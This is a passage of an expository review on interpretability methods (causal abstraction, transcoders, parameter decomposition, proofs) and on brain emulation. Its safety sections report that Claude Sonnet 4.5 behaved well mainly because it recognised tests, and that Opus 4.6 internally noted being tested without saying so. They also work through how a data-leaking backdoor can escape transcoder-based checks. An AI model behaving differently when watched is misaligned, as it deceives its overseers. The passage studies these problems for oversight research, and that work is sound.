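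Another option is to require the map to keep the parts separate, as Chalmers wanted. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, show that a reversible map can fail to do this. Their example replaces two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with $y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $y_2 = x_2$, where $\oplus$ is XOR. Reading $x_1$ now requires both $y_1$ and $y_2$, and setting $x_1$ to 0 means copying $y_2$ into $y_1$ rather than fixing a single variable at a constant value.

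They start with coordinates that a researcher has divided into blocks, one for each concept. They prove that reversible changes within each block, followed by a reordering of the coordinates, preserve every description built on the blocks. Any other reversible change breaks at least one such description, though it may leave others intact. In a small synthetic experiment, they also transferred interventions between independently trained models with roughly the intended effects. Their theorem helps compare two representations, but it takes the blocks as given, and finding the right blocks is usually the hard part in a trained network.

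### Simplicity, new inputs and other networks

A researcher could also allow non-linear maps but prefer simple ones. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, there is no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers never settled the same question in an earlier debate about probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. Simplicity also didn't single out one explanation in the XOR experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that having one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

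Comparing a trained network with a random one is more informative. The eight-layer map matched Pythia models with random weights, so its success with a trained model is no evidence that the model runs the algorithm. A linear map's success is some evidence, because the linear map did much worse earlier in training. But this comparison wouldn't reveal that a unit in the adding network is idle, because the map there is about as simple as possible.

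Requiring a map to work on new inputs rules out maps that have memorised their examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible maps on sentences with names that weren't in the maps' training data, the IIA was low. Geiger and colleagues give the best argument for this requirement, which is that people rarely want to explain only the behaviour they have already seen. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If the child has learned a general rule, it should also work for arrows. A description that uses the system's own way of representing things should extend to such cases, while a contrived one probably won't. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that causal variables identified with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would succeed on unfamiliar versions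 of a task.

How much this requirement excludes depends on what counts as new. The false description of the adding network holds for every possible set of three numbers, so testing more numbers will never expose it. Pruning the network will, because deleting the units that don't affect the output removes $w$. The description then no longer matches the network, although the network adds exactly as before.

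Sun and Toneva avoid choosing a single description. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Besides the hand-programmed networks that detect permutations, they compared variants of language models that choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Other researchers had already found that GPT-2 models do this with one circuit and Pythia models with another. The similarity scores were consistent with that finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters came out as equivalent, so studying the small one might be enough to explain how both do the task.

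However, the method depends on earlier interpretation. Sun and Toneva made variants of the language models by altering parts that other researchers had concluded were outside the circuit. If those researchers were wrong, the variants may not share a procedure. The method must also restrict alignment maps, because if every map is allowed, every network implements every interpretation. Finally, it can show that two networks work alike without showing how they work.

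### Which claims the evidence supports

Since none of these restrictions guarantees a unique description, researchers need to be careful about what they conclude from a passed test. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about networks by a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It separates correlations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case. They apply it to a model's refusals:

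| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | Someone can tell from this layer whether the model will refuse | The layer computes the refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Interventions here affect refusal under the conditions tested | This is the only mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
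| A certain change would have made the model refuse one prompt that it answered | The change would have worked on that run | The change would work on other prompts |

A high IIA is evidence that certain swaps, made with a certain map, have the predicted effects, but it does not establish that the network runs the proposed algorithm and no other.

Joshi and colleagues say that evidence identifies an equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that the available tests can't distinguish. New kinds of test can divide the class. For example, a magnet distinguishes a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one that looks and weighs the same. Similarly, deleting idle units distinguishes the two descriptions of the adding network.

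### Does it matter if several descriptions pass?

Having more than one description pass can matter a lot to someone who wants to know the reason behind an output. If "refuses because the request is dangerous" and "refuses because it looks like a test" both pass for the same model, the researcher still doesn't know which is right. Méloux and colleagues call their results a serious identifiability problem, though they leave open whether an explanation has to be unique.

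Others are less worried. Chalmers points out that a single computer can run several programs at once, and that each description of it can be objectively true. He argues that descriptions would be empty only if every system fitted every one of them. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Geiger and colleagues go furthest and are willing to call even a contrived match a genuine implementation, because anyone who has the map can control the network exactly as described. They add that many true claims of this kind explain very little.

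The relaxed view seems right for descriptions at different levels. "Adds three numbers" and "adds $b$ and $c$ first" can both be true, since the second is just more detailed. The view also seems right for some competing descriptions at the same level. If a network carries $a$, $b$ and $c$ to its last unit and adds them all at once, then "adds $a$ and $b$ first" and "adds $b$ and $c$ first" both pass the test with a rotation. Each correctly predicts the results of its own swaps, and using either seems harmless.

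It is wrong for rival descriptions that agree on the tested swaps but disagree about something that may happen in practice. The two accounts of refusal make different predictions about a dangerous request that doesn't look like a test, so a researcher should try such requests before trusting either account. The descriptions of the adding network make different predictions about what happens if someone prunes it. A perfect match between an algorithm and a Pythia model with random weights doesn't help predict what the model will write when nobody intervenes.

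So whether the extra descriptions are harmful depends on which inputs and changes the user cares about, and the choice of maps should depend on them too. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction on maps to vary between tasks and kinds of system, so one that works for language models may not work for brains.

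## What partial explanations of a network leave out

Researchers have to think of a description before they can test it by causal abstraction. They can do this for a network that adds three numbers, but nobody could write down every step by which a large language model drafts a contract or refuses a request. Researchers have therefore tried to produce explanations automatically, usually by training a second, more readable network to stand in for parts of the first. These explanations cover much more of the network, but they are never complete, and they may omit what someone needed to know.

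### Replacement models

A single unit in a transformer's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so a list of active units explains little. A transcoder is a more readable substitute for an MLP. It has many more units, called features, but training penalises it for using many of them at once, so only a few are active on any input. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as being inside an acronym. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to study a circuit in GPT-2 small that deals with whether one number is greater than another.

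Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs of a model at once. Their features read the network's state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The estimated output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ are the activations of the features in layer $\ell'$ and $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ are learned weights. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, built such "cross-layer transcoders" for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial one:

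| Original model | Features | Average number active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

The replacement model is the original model with its MLPs swapped out. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would presumably be higher on ordinary text. Errors build up because each layer of the replacement works from the slightly wrong results of the layers before it.

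To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the transcoder missed. They run the original network on the prompt, record the error $e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$ in each layer, and include it as a fixed term. They also hold the attention patterns at their original values. The resulting model has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this is no evidence for the explanation. Even a transcoder that always output zero would give the same match, because the error terms would then contain the MLPs' full output.

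A better guide is how much of the output depends on the error terms. The team draws an "attribution graph", with nodes for the words of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. For example, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", a model continues with "DAG". The graph has a path to the answer from each of the last three words, through features for writing that word's first letter. An error node has arrows going out but none coming in, so its influence can't be traced any further back. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% began at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% could be traced to the prompt.

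Cutting a graph down to a readable size leaves out still more. For another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes accounted for 87% of the inputs to the important nodes. A version with 55 nodes accounted for 70%, and one with 27 nodes for 58%.

The errors also tend to be large where an explanation would be most useful. One prompt was a request for a program to steal passwords, partly written in scrambled letters. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They point out that the transcoder had probably learned little about such unusual text.

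Other omissions don't appear as errors. When the model chose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced the answer, "B", to a feature that marks the correct option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model does this through attention, and the method takes the attention patterns as given.

### The right output by the wrong route

Even where the features account for the network's activations, the explanation may be wrong about the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features in the replacement and making the corresponding change in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed the activations better but seemed to predict these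 effects slightly less accurately.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that Olah calls very preliminary, shows how a good match can hide a wrong mechanism. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Trained on varied inputs, a transcoder found these same two features for each number. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that recognises this one input and writes out the whole answer. The original network has no such feature.

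A simpler case shows why this happens. Suppose the original returns three non-negative numbers unchanged, and the training inputs are either $(1,1,1)$ or lists with a single non-zero number between 0 and 1. A faithful transcoder has one feature for each number. A memorising transcoder has the features

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3), \qquad m = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2),$$

with $h_2$ and $h_3$ built like $h_1$, and its $i$-th output is $h_i + m$.

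| Input | Original's output | Memorising transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0), not in training | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Neither transcoder makes errors in training. But on $(1,1,1)$ the faithful one needs three active features, while the memorising one needs only $m$. The penalty on active features, which makes the explanation readable, therefore favours the memorising transcoder, whose explanation is false.

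Olah's proposed remedy is to compare derivatives as well as outputs. The Jacobian $J$ of a layer records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Training can penalise the difference

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared differences between the entries. Computing this in full would be too expensive, so Olah estimates it by nudging the input in random directions. At $(1,1,1)$, nudging the first number changes only the first output of the original but all three outputs of the memorising transcoder. Six of the nine entries are therefore wrong by 1, and the penalty is 6, although the outputs are identical. In Olah's experiment, the penalty got rid of the memorising feature and left some of the other features slightly distorted.

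This is promising, but Olah describes ways it could go wrong. A transcoder could learn features with very large weights that are barely active, which would fix its derivatives with little loss of sparsity. Matching the derivatives exactly may also be undesirable if each of the original's units serves several purposes, because its derivatives then include side effects that a clean explanation should ignore. The penalty also tests the match only near the training inputs. Two layers that compute the same function everywhere also have the same derivatives everywhere, even if they work differently inside.

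*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy network with a known mechanism to show that cross-layer transcoders can also turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of single-step ones. Suppose that layer 1 works out whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both true, and layer 2 combines the result with $x_3$. A faithful transcoder uses one feature for each step. But a single feature in layer 1 could detect that all three are true and write the results for both layers. This transcoder needs fewer active features and its outputs are correct, but its explanation omits the intermediate step. That would mislead somebody who wanted to know whether a model works out an answer or has memorised it.

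Features can also be too specific for the question. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Larger transcoders had more specialised features. The researchers handle this by grouping related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

### Splitting up the weights

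Parameter decomposition avoids training a substitute. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write the network's own weights as a sum of components,

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n.$$

They look for components that are individually simple, with each input needing as few of them as possible. Removing a component that is irrelevant to an input should not change the output for that input.

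With every component switched on, the explanation is guaranteed to be the original network, so it can't give a different answer on a new input the way the memorising transcoder does on $(1,1,0)$. Removing a component is also a definite change to the original's weights, whereas removing a transcoder's feature may not correspond to any such change. A weight matrix that handles a hundred concepts in two dimensions can't have a separate piece for each concept.

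But pieces that add up to the right total can still be the wrong pieces, just as $100 - 95$ equals 5 but may not be how somebody arrived at 5. The layer that returns three numbers unchanged has the identity matrix as its weights, and the natural split is into three pieces that copy one number each. Another split has one piece that handles $(1,1,1)$ by itself and two that make up the difference on other inputs. If $(1,1,1)$ is 5% of the data and the other inputs have a single non-zero number, equally often in each place, the natural split needs 1.1 pieces per input on average and the other needs 2.6. A method that minimises this average will produce the natural split. If $(1,1,1)$ were half of the data, it would produce the other one, with 1.8 pieces against 2.0. The result still depends on the data, as it does for transcoders, but here a bad split can only mislead the reader about how the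 work is divided.

The larger obstacle is the amount of computation required. In the original method, every component is as big as the network, and the results are sensitive to the training settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduces the computation by splitting each matrix into very simple pieces and learning how much each piece matters on each input. It then switches the unimportant pieces partly off at random and checks that the output stays the same. It was still tested only on networks slightly larger than the toy models in the first paper. Someone also has to work out what each piece does, because the method doesn't label them.

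### Explanations as proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a much stricter standard: an explanation should help prove something about the network. They judge an explanation by the accuracy the proof guarantees and by the proof's length, measured by how much computation it takes to check.

Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that output the largest of several numbers. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this proof is very long and requires no understanding of the network. A proof that accuracy is at least 0% is very short but useless. An explanation of how the network works helps to find a proof that is shorter than the first and more informative than the second.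 These networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to, so much of the proof can consider 4,096 pairs of numbers instead of 16.8 million lists. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is weak, because the proof must allow for the worst case wherever the explanation doesn't apply. The researchers compared 102 proof strategies on networks trained with 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

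Two follow-ups from the same year tested explanations of other small networks. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, by Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, showed that the MLP units in the Pizza networks act together like the rectangles that approximate the area under a curve, which makes it possible to bound the layer's output without trying every input. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and checking the proof took a third of the time needed to try every case. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from other researchers' earlier published explanations of such networks, which suggests that an explanation can seem convincing and still omit most of what makes the network work.

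The standard may be too strict for large models, because small unexplained effects add up. Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 5 over its rival, and each unexplained part can change that lead by 1 in either direction. With three unexplained parts, the network is certain to be right, but with ten, the lead could fall by 10, so a right answer is no longer guaranteed. Yet if the ten changes were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the network would be right about 95% of the time. A real model has far more than ten unexplained parts. One could assume they are independent and give an estimate instead of a proof, but that assumption fails for a backdoor, in which many small parts work together.

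A guarantee also covers only what it states. "At least 95% accurate on these inputs" allows any behaviour at all on the remaining 5%.

### What each safety use requires

Few uses of interpretability need anything as strong as a proof:

| Use | What the explanation must provide |
|---|---|
| Detecting a known behaviour | An internal signal that reliably accompanies it |
| Changing a known behaviour | An intervention with the intended effect and tolerable side effects |
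| Finding the cause of one incident | The main influences on that output, confirmed by interventions |
| Ruling out hidden misbehaviour | Coverage of rare inputs and of everything still unexplained |

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that some uses of interpretability require little understanding of the network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers computed a steering vector for "this is a test" from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't know how the model recognises tests or what else the vector affects, but they only needed the intervention to show that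 the 0% was misleading.

Natural language autoencoders are useful for similar reasons. One network turns a model's activations into a text description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. The descriptions still helped them find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. They confirmed the findings by independent methods. Such checks make an imperfect explanation safe to use in this way, because a false lead wastes some time but doesn't by itself produce a false conclusion.

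Ruling something out is different, because a missed case leaves no lead to check. Suppose that deleting a layer changes a model's next-word probabilities by an average KL divergence of 5, and that putting a transcoder in its place reduces this loss to 0.05. The transcoder explains 99% of the loss. Now suppose that the model has a backdoor. On one token in 100,000, it is almost certain to write a command that leaks private data. The transcoder has missed the backdoor completely and gives that command a probability of $e^{-20}$, about one in 500 million. The divergence on that token is about 20, which adds

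$$\frac{20}{100{,}000} = 0.0002$$

to the average. This is only 0.4% of the loss that remains unexplained. If somebody repaired the transcoder so that it captured the backdoor perfectly, its score would rise from 99% to 99.004%. And if the trigger never appeared in the test data, the score wouldn't change at all. This is the earlier problem of rare inputs, transferred from the copy of a network to its explanation.

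Real scores can mislead in the same direction. Sparse autoencoders are like transcoders, except that they reconstruct a layer's activations instead of predicting its output. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best at a single layer typically made a language model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An autoencoder that captured only half, or even a tenth, of a model's features might still increase the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

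The error on each input is more useful than the average error for ruling out rare misbehaviour. Since the original model is running anyway, a developer could measure the transcoder's error on each request and treat a large error as a warning. The scrambled request for malware would probably have triggered this warning, but a lot of harmless but odd text would trigger it too. A small error also would not prove that the explanation had the mechanism right.

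### The dispute over complete explanations

Several leading researchers no longer make a complete account their main aim. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They choose a task that stands in for a real safety problem, try the simplest methods first, and judge a method by whether it helps. They changed their approach partly because they were disappointed with sparse autoencoders. The reconstruction errors didn't seem to be going away, and the team didn't know how to interpret improvements in them, because nobody knew how small an error was small enough. They had also expected detectors built from sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

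Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into readable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at several levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their outputs reveal less. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Another reason for the change is a series of incidents that needed investigation, including attacks on real computer systems.

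*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes this change, arguing that researchers who must beat simpler methods on a task will keep whatever improves the score, even if it doesn't add to anyone's understanding. It also warns that a system that describes activations in words may invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect. Nanda and colleagues would probably accept part of this criticism. They don't want everyone to stop searching for complete explanations, which they call one bet among several, and they suggest testing any claim to understanding by its predictions.

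The best reason to keep looking for complete accounts is that nothing less would be enough for the last row of the table. The researchers who corrected the tests of Sonnet 4.5 could subtract the model's tendency to recognise the tests because they already suspected it. Their success is no evidence about tendencies that nobody had thought of. Still, a complete account may not be achievable, and a developer may be safer using several imperfect checks now than waiting for a perfect one that is never developed.

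Some researchers think a complete explanation is more achievable than it seems. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that networks were never as tangled as the field believed, and that people should study a network's own units instead of training substitutes such as transcoders. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of units have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, many of the problems with transcoders would disappear, because the explanation would use the network's own parts.

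Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, however, thinks people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The two estimates are less contradictory than they look, since they probably measure different things. Knowing what a unit responds to is much less than knowing how millions of units combine to produce a decision.

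It also matters which inputs the labels came from. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post by the forum user testingthewaters (2026), discusses a companion study in which removing the weakest 92% of unit activations increased a model's loss by only 2.9%. In the post, testingthewaters asks whether such results hold for nonsense, for patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and for attempts to break its safeguards. A simple test would be whether someone using the explanation can predict the model's response to such inputs better than someone who has only read the prompt.

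## How much biological detail a brain emulation needs

Anyone copying a brain must decide what to measure, because a brain has no file of weights as an artificial network does, and nobody knows which parts of its biology correspond to those weights. A connectome, a map of the synapses between neurons, might be enough, or the copy might also need the ion channels in each cell, the proteins at each synapse or the hormones in the blood.

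### Scale separation

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom treat how much biological detail a brain emulation needs as a question about scale separation. A system has scale separation if someone can predict its large-scale behaviour without tracking its small-scale details. Computers have it, since programmers can follow the bits without following the electric currents, and this makes software emulators possible. Lasers have it too, since equations that leave out individual atoms can describe how the patterns of light grow and decay. Turbulent fluids don't, so predicting their large-scale flow requires simulating the small scales too.

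In symbols, let $x$ be the detailed state, $f$ the rule that gives the next state, and $\tau$ a summary that leaves out detail. The scales separate if there is a rule $F$ for the summaries alone such that

$$\tau(f(x)) \approx F(\tau(x))$$

for every $x$. This is like the two-routes condition in causal abstraction, with the passage of time in place of an intervention.

Suppose a memory cell holds a voltage between 0 and 1, and at each step its circuit pushes any value above 0.5 up to 1 and any value below 0.5 down to 0. The voltages 0.8 and 0.9 both count as "high" and both stay high, so the exact value doesn't matter. Now suppose each step instead doubles the value and drops the whole-number part of the result. The values 0.24 and 0.26 both count as "low", but they become 0.48 and 0.52, which are low and high. Knowing only that the value is low is no longer enough to predict the next step,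 and predicting each further step requires one more binary digit of the starting value.

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has at least one cut-off, somewhere between atoms and the whole organ, below which the details stop mattering. If it has none, they say, brain emulation is infeasible. One candidate is the synapse, where a simple model of how signals and synaptic strengths change might replace the detailed chemistry. Another is the molecular level, where a model might track concentrations instead of individual molecules. They think a cut-off above single neurons, at the level of small columns of cortex, is less likely. They also cite Houweling and Brecht (2008), who found that stimulating individual neurons could influence an animal's sensory decisions. Small disturbances can therefore change behaviour, which is a reason not to average over neurons but doesn't show that a model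 has to include molecules.

### Eleven levels and a ladder of success

The roadmap came out of a workshop in Oxford in 2007, where John Fiala proposed a scale of possible models. In Sandberg and Bostrom's adapted version, each level from 4 to 10 includes everything in the one before it:

| Level | Name | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
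| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Functional areas and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Neurons or groups of neurons, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual firing and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in parts of each cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
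| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where they are inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The positions of molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Models near the top of the table need little computing power, but building them requires knowing what each brain area computes. Models near the bottom require only well-understood physics, but they may need an unattainable amount of computing power.

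Most of the workshop's participants thought emulation would need a model at levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought some elements from levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Fiala argued that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to one person's brain, but that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels, chemical messengers and proteins contribute to the computation. The poll was informal, and the roadmap's acknowledgements list only thirteen participants.

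The required level also depends on what counts as success. Sandberg and Bostrom give a separate ladder for that:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1a, 1b | A parts list, and a complete scan |
| 2 | A database that combines the two |
| 3 | Activity of the kind a brain produces, such as sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Activity more like that of one particular brain than of any other |
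| 6a | The ability to fill a social role, such as a job |
| 6b | Subjective experience of the kind the original would have had |
| 6c | Being a continuation of the original person |

They set the last three aside as too poorly understood. The fifth is weaker than it looks, because an emulation could resemble Alice's brain more than anyone else's and still differ from it in ways that would alarm her friends.

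In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues set their own threshold, which they call a "minimal brain emulation". It requires a complete and verified connectome, diverse cell types, several compartments per neuron, interacting systems of neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons respond), and connections that grow and disappear. It also covers roughly the whole body's nervous system and runs in time steps of microseconds or less. This corresponds to about level 5 or 6 on the 2008 scale. A model that treats each neuron as a single point does not meet this threshold, although it needs much less computation. They estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 million operations per second with one compartment and 4 million with five.

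The threshold is only a definition, and Zanichelli and colleagues call the choice of essential variables a "strictly empirical question". They plan to collect as much detail as possible about worms, fish larvae and flies, then learn which details a model can leave out. If a point-neuron model predicted everything about a fly, they would presumably have to lower the threshold.

### What a wiring diagram leaves open

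Two circuits with the same connectome can behave differently, and circuits can behave alike even when their properties differ. Much of the evidence comes from a small group of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs. Three types of neuron in this circuit fire in turn to produce the pyloric rhythm. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the properties that matter for the circuit's activity vary two- to sixfold between animals, although healthy animals all produce a good enough rhythm. The crabs also cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity. The rhythm breaks down only in extreme conditions, and the differences between animals then become visible.

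*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (Fournier, Alonso and Marder, 2025) uses a modified version of a model by Prinz, Bucher and Marder. The model has three neurons and 34 adjustable conductances, seven for the synapses and 27 for the cells, which determine how much current can flow through each kind of channel or synapse. An automatic search found 100 sets of values that produced similar, realistic rhythms from the same wiring, even though the values varied manyfold between sets. Parameters also vary widely in a simpler model in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, where seven of the 15 range over more than 94% of the values allowed.

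Fournier and colleagues then changed the conductances at random, by up to 100%, and checked whether the rhythm persisted. All 100 models tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to the ion channels in their cells. This is a difficulty for building an emulation from a connectome, which shows synapses but not ion channels. Part of the difference may arise because the test changed 27 conductances in the cells and only seven in the synapses.

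The same wiring can also support several behaviours. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (Fyon, Franci and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of a network that controls four legs. The network switched from a gallop to a trot when a simulated neuromodulator adjusted the ion channels of certain neurons, without any change in the network's connections. The switch worked in 200 versions of the network whose conductances varied up to fivefold. The researchers designed the network to do this, so the result is evidence of what fixed wiring allows, not of how real animals change gait.

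The best direct test so far used the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons and the best-studied connectome of any animal. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023) stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and recorded the others' responses. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, stimulating one neuron produced a response in the other that was reliable enough to pass a strict statistical test.

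They compared the responses with a connectome-based simulation that used the number of synapses to set each connection's strength and gene expression to set its sign (excitatory or inhibitory). Pairs with a strong predicted response tended to respond more strongly. Over all pairs, however, the agreement had an $R^2$ below zero (1 would be perfect), so the predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair. When the team fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements without adding connections, the agreement improved but was still poor.

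Neurons also signal outside the wiring by releasing chemicals that drift to other cells, and a connectome doesn't show this. Mutant worms in which most of this signalling was defective matched the connectome somewhat better than normal worms did. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that had a connection in normal worms but not in the mutants, which they regard as candidates for purely wireless signalling. Their measured map also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the connectome did.

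These results may not generalise far. The worms were immobilised and carried genetic changes that made them sluggish, and the simulation may have failed because of its other assumptions. Drifting chemicals may also matter less in a large brain, where they have to travel further. But many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse between them showed no functional connection, and that finding doesn't depend on the simulation. A researcher quoted by the McGovern Institute at MIT concludes that a wiring diagram alone isn't enough to simulate a brain, and wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

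### How recordings help

Recordings can supply some of what the wiring leaves out. Suppose that neuron 1 receives an outside input of 1 plus half the activity of neuron 2, and neuron 2 receives half the activity of neuron 1. The connectome shows all this, but it doesn't show the gains $g_1$ and $g_2$, which determine how strongly each cell responds to what it receives:

$$r_1 = g_1(1 + 0.5\,r_2), \qquad r_2 = g_2(0.5\,r_1).$$

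Three circuits with this wiring behave as follows:

| Gains | Activity of neuron 1 | Activity of neuron 2 | Neuron 2 with an extra input of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1 = 1,\ g_2 = 1$ | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| $g_1 = 2,\ g_2 = 0.5$ | 2.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| $g_1 = 1.5,\ g_2 = 1.5$ | 3.43 | 2.57 | 6.00 |

Recording only neuron 2 can rule out the third circuit but can't distinguish the first two, even though neuron 1 is twice as active in one as in the other. Longer recordings wouldn't help, because the activity of neuron 2 depends only on the product of the gains. Recording neuron 1 as well, or stimulating neuron 2, would distinguish the first two circuits. If the two neurons were of the same type and had equal gains, recording either one would be enough.

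Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a theory of this problem for large networks with known wiring. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, their work shows that a connectome often allows many patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons can be enough to identify the right one. That would be very useful for large brains, in which nobody can record every neuron. But the theory assumes that the wiring is complete and that the unknown properties are of a kind the model includes. The worm's wireless signals violate the first assumption.

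### Where simple models are enough

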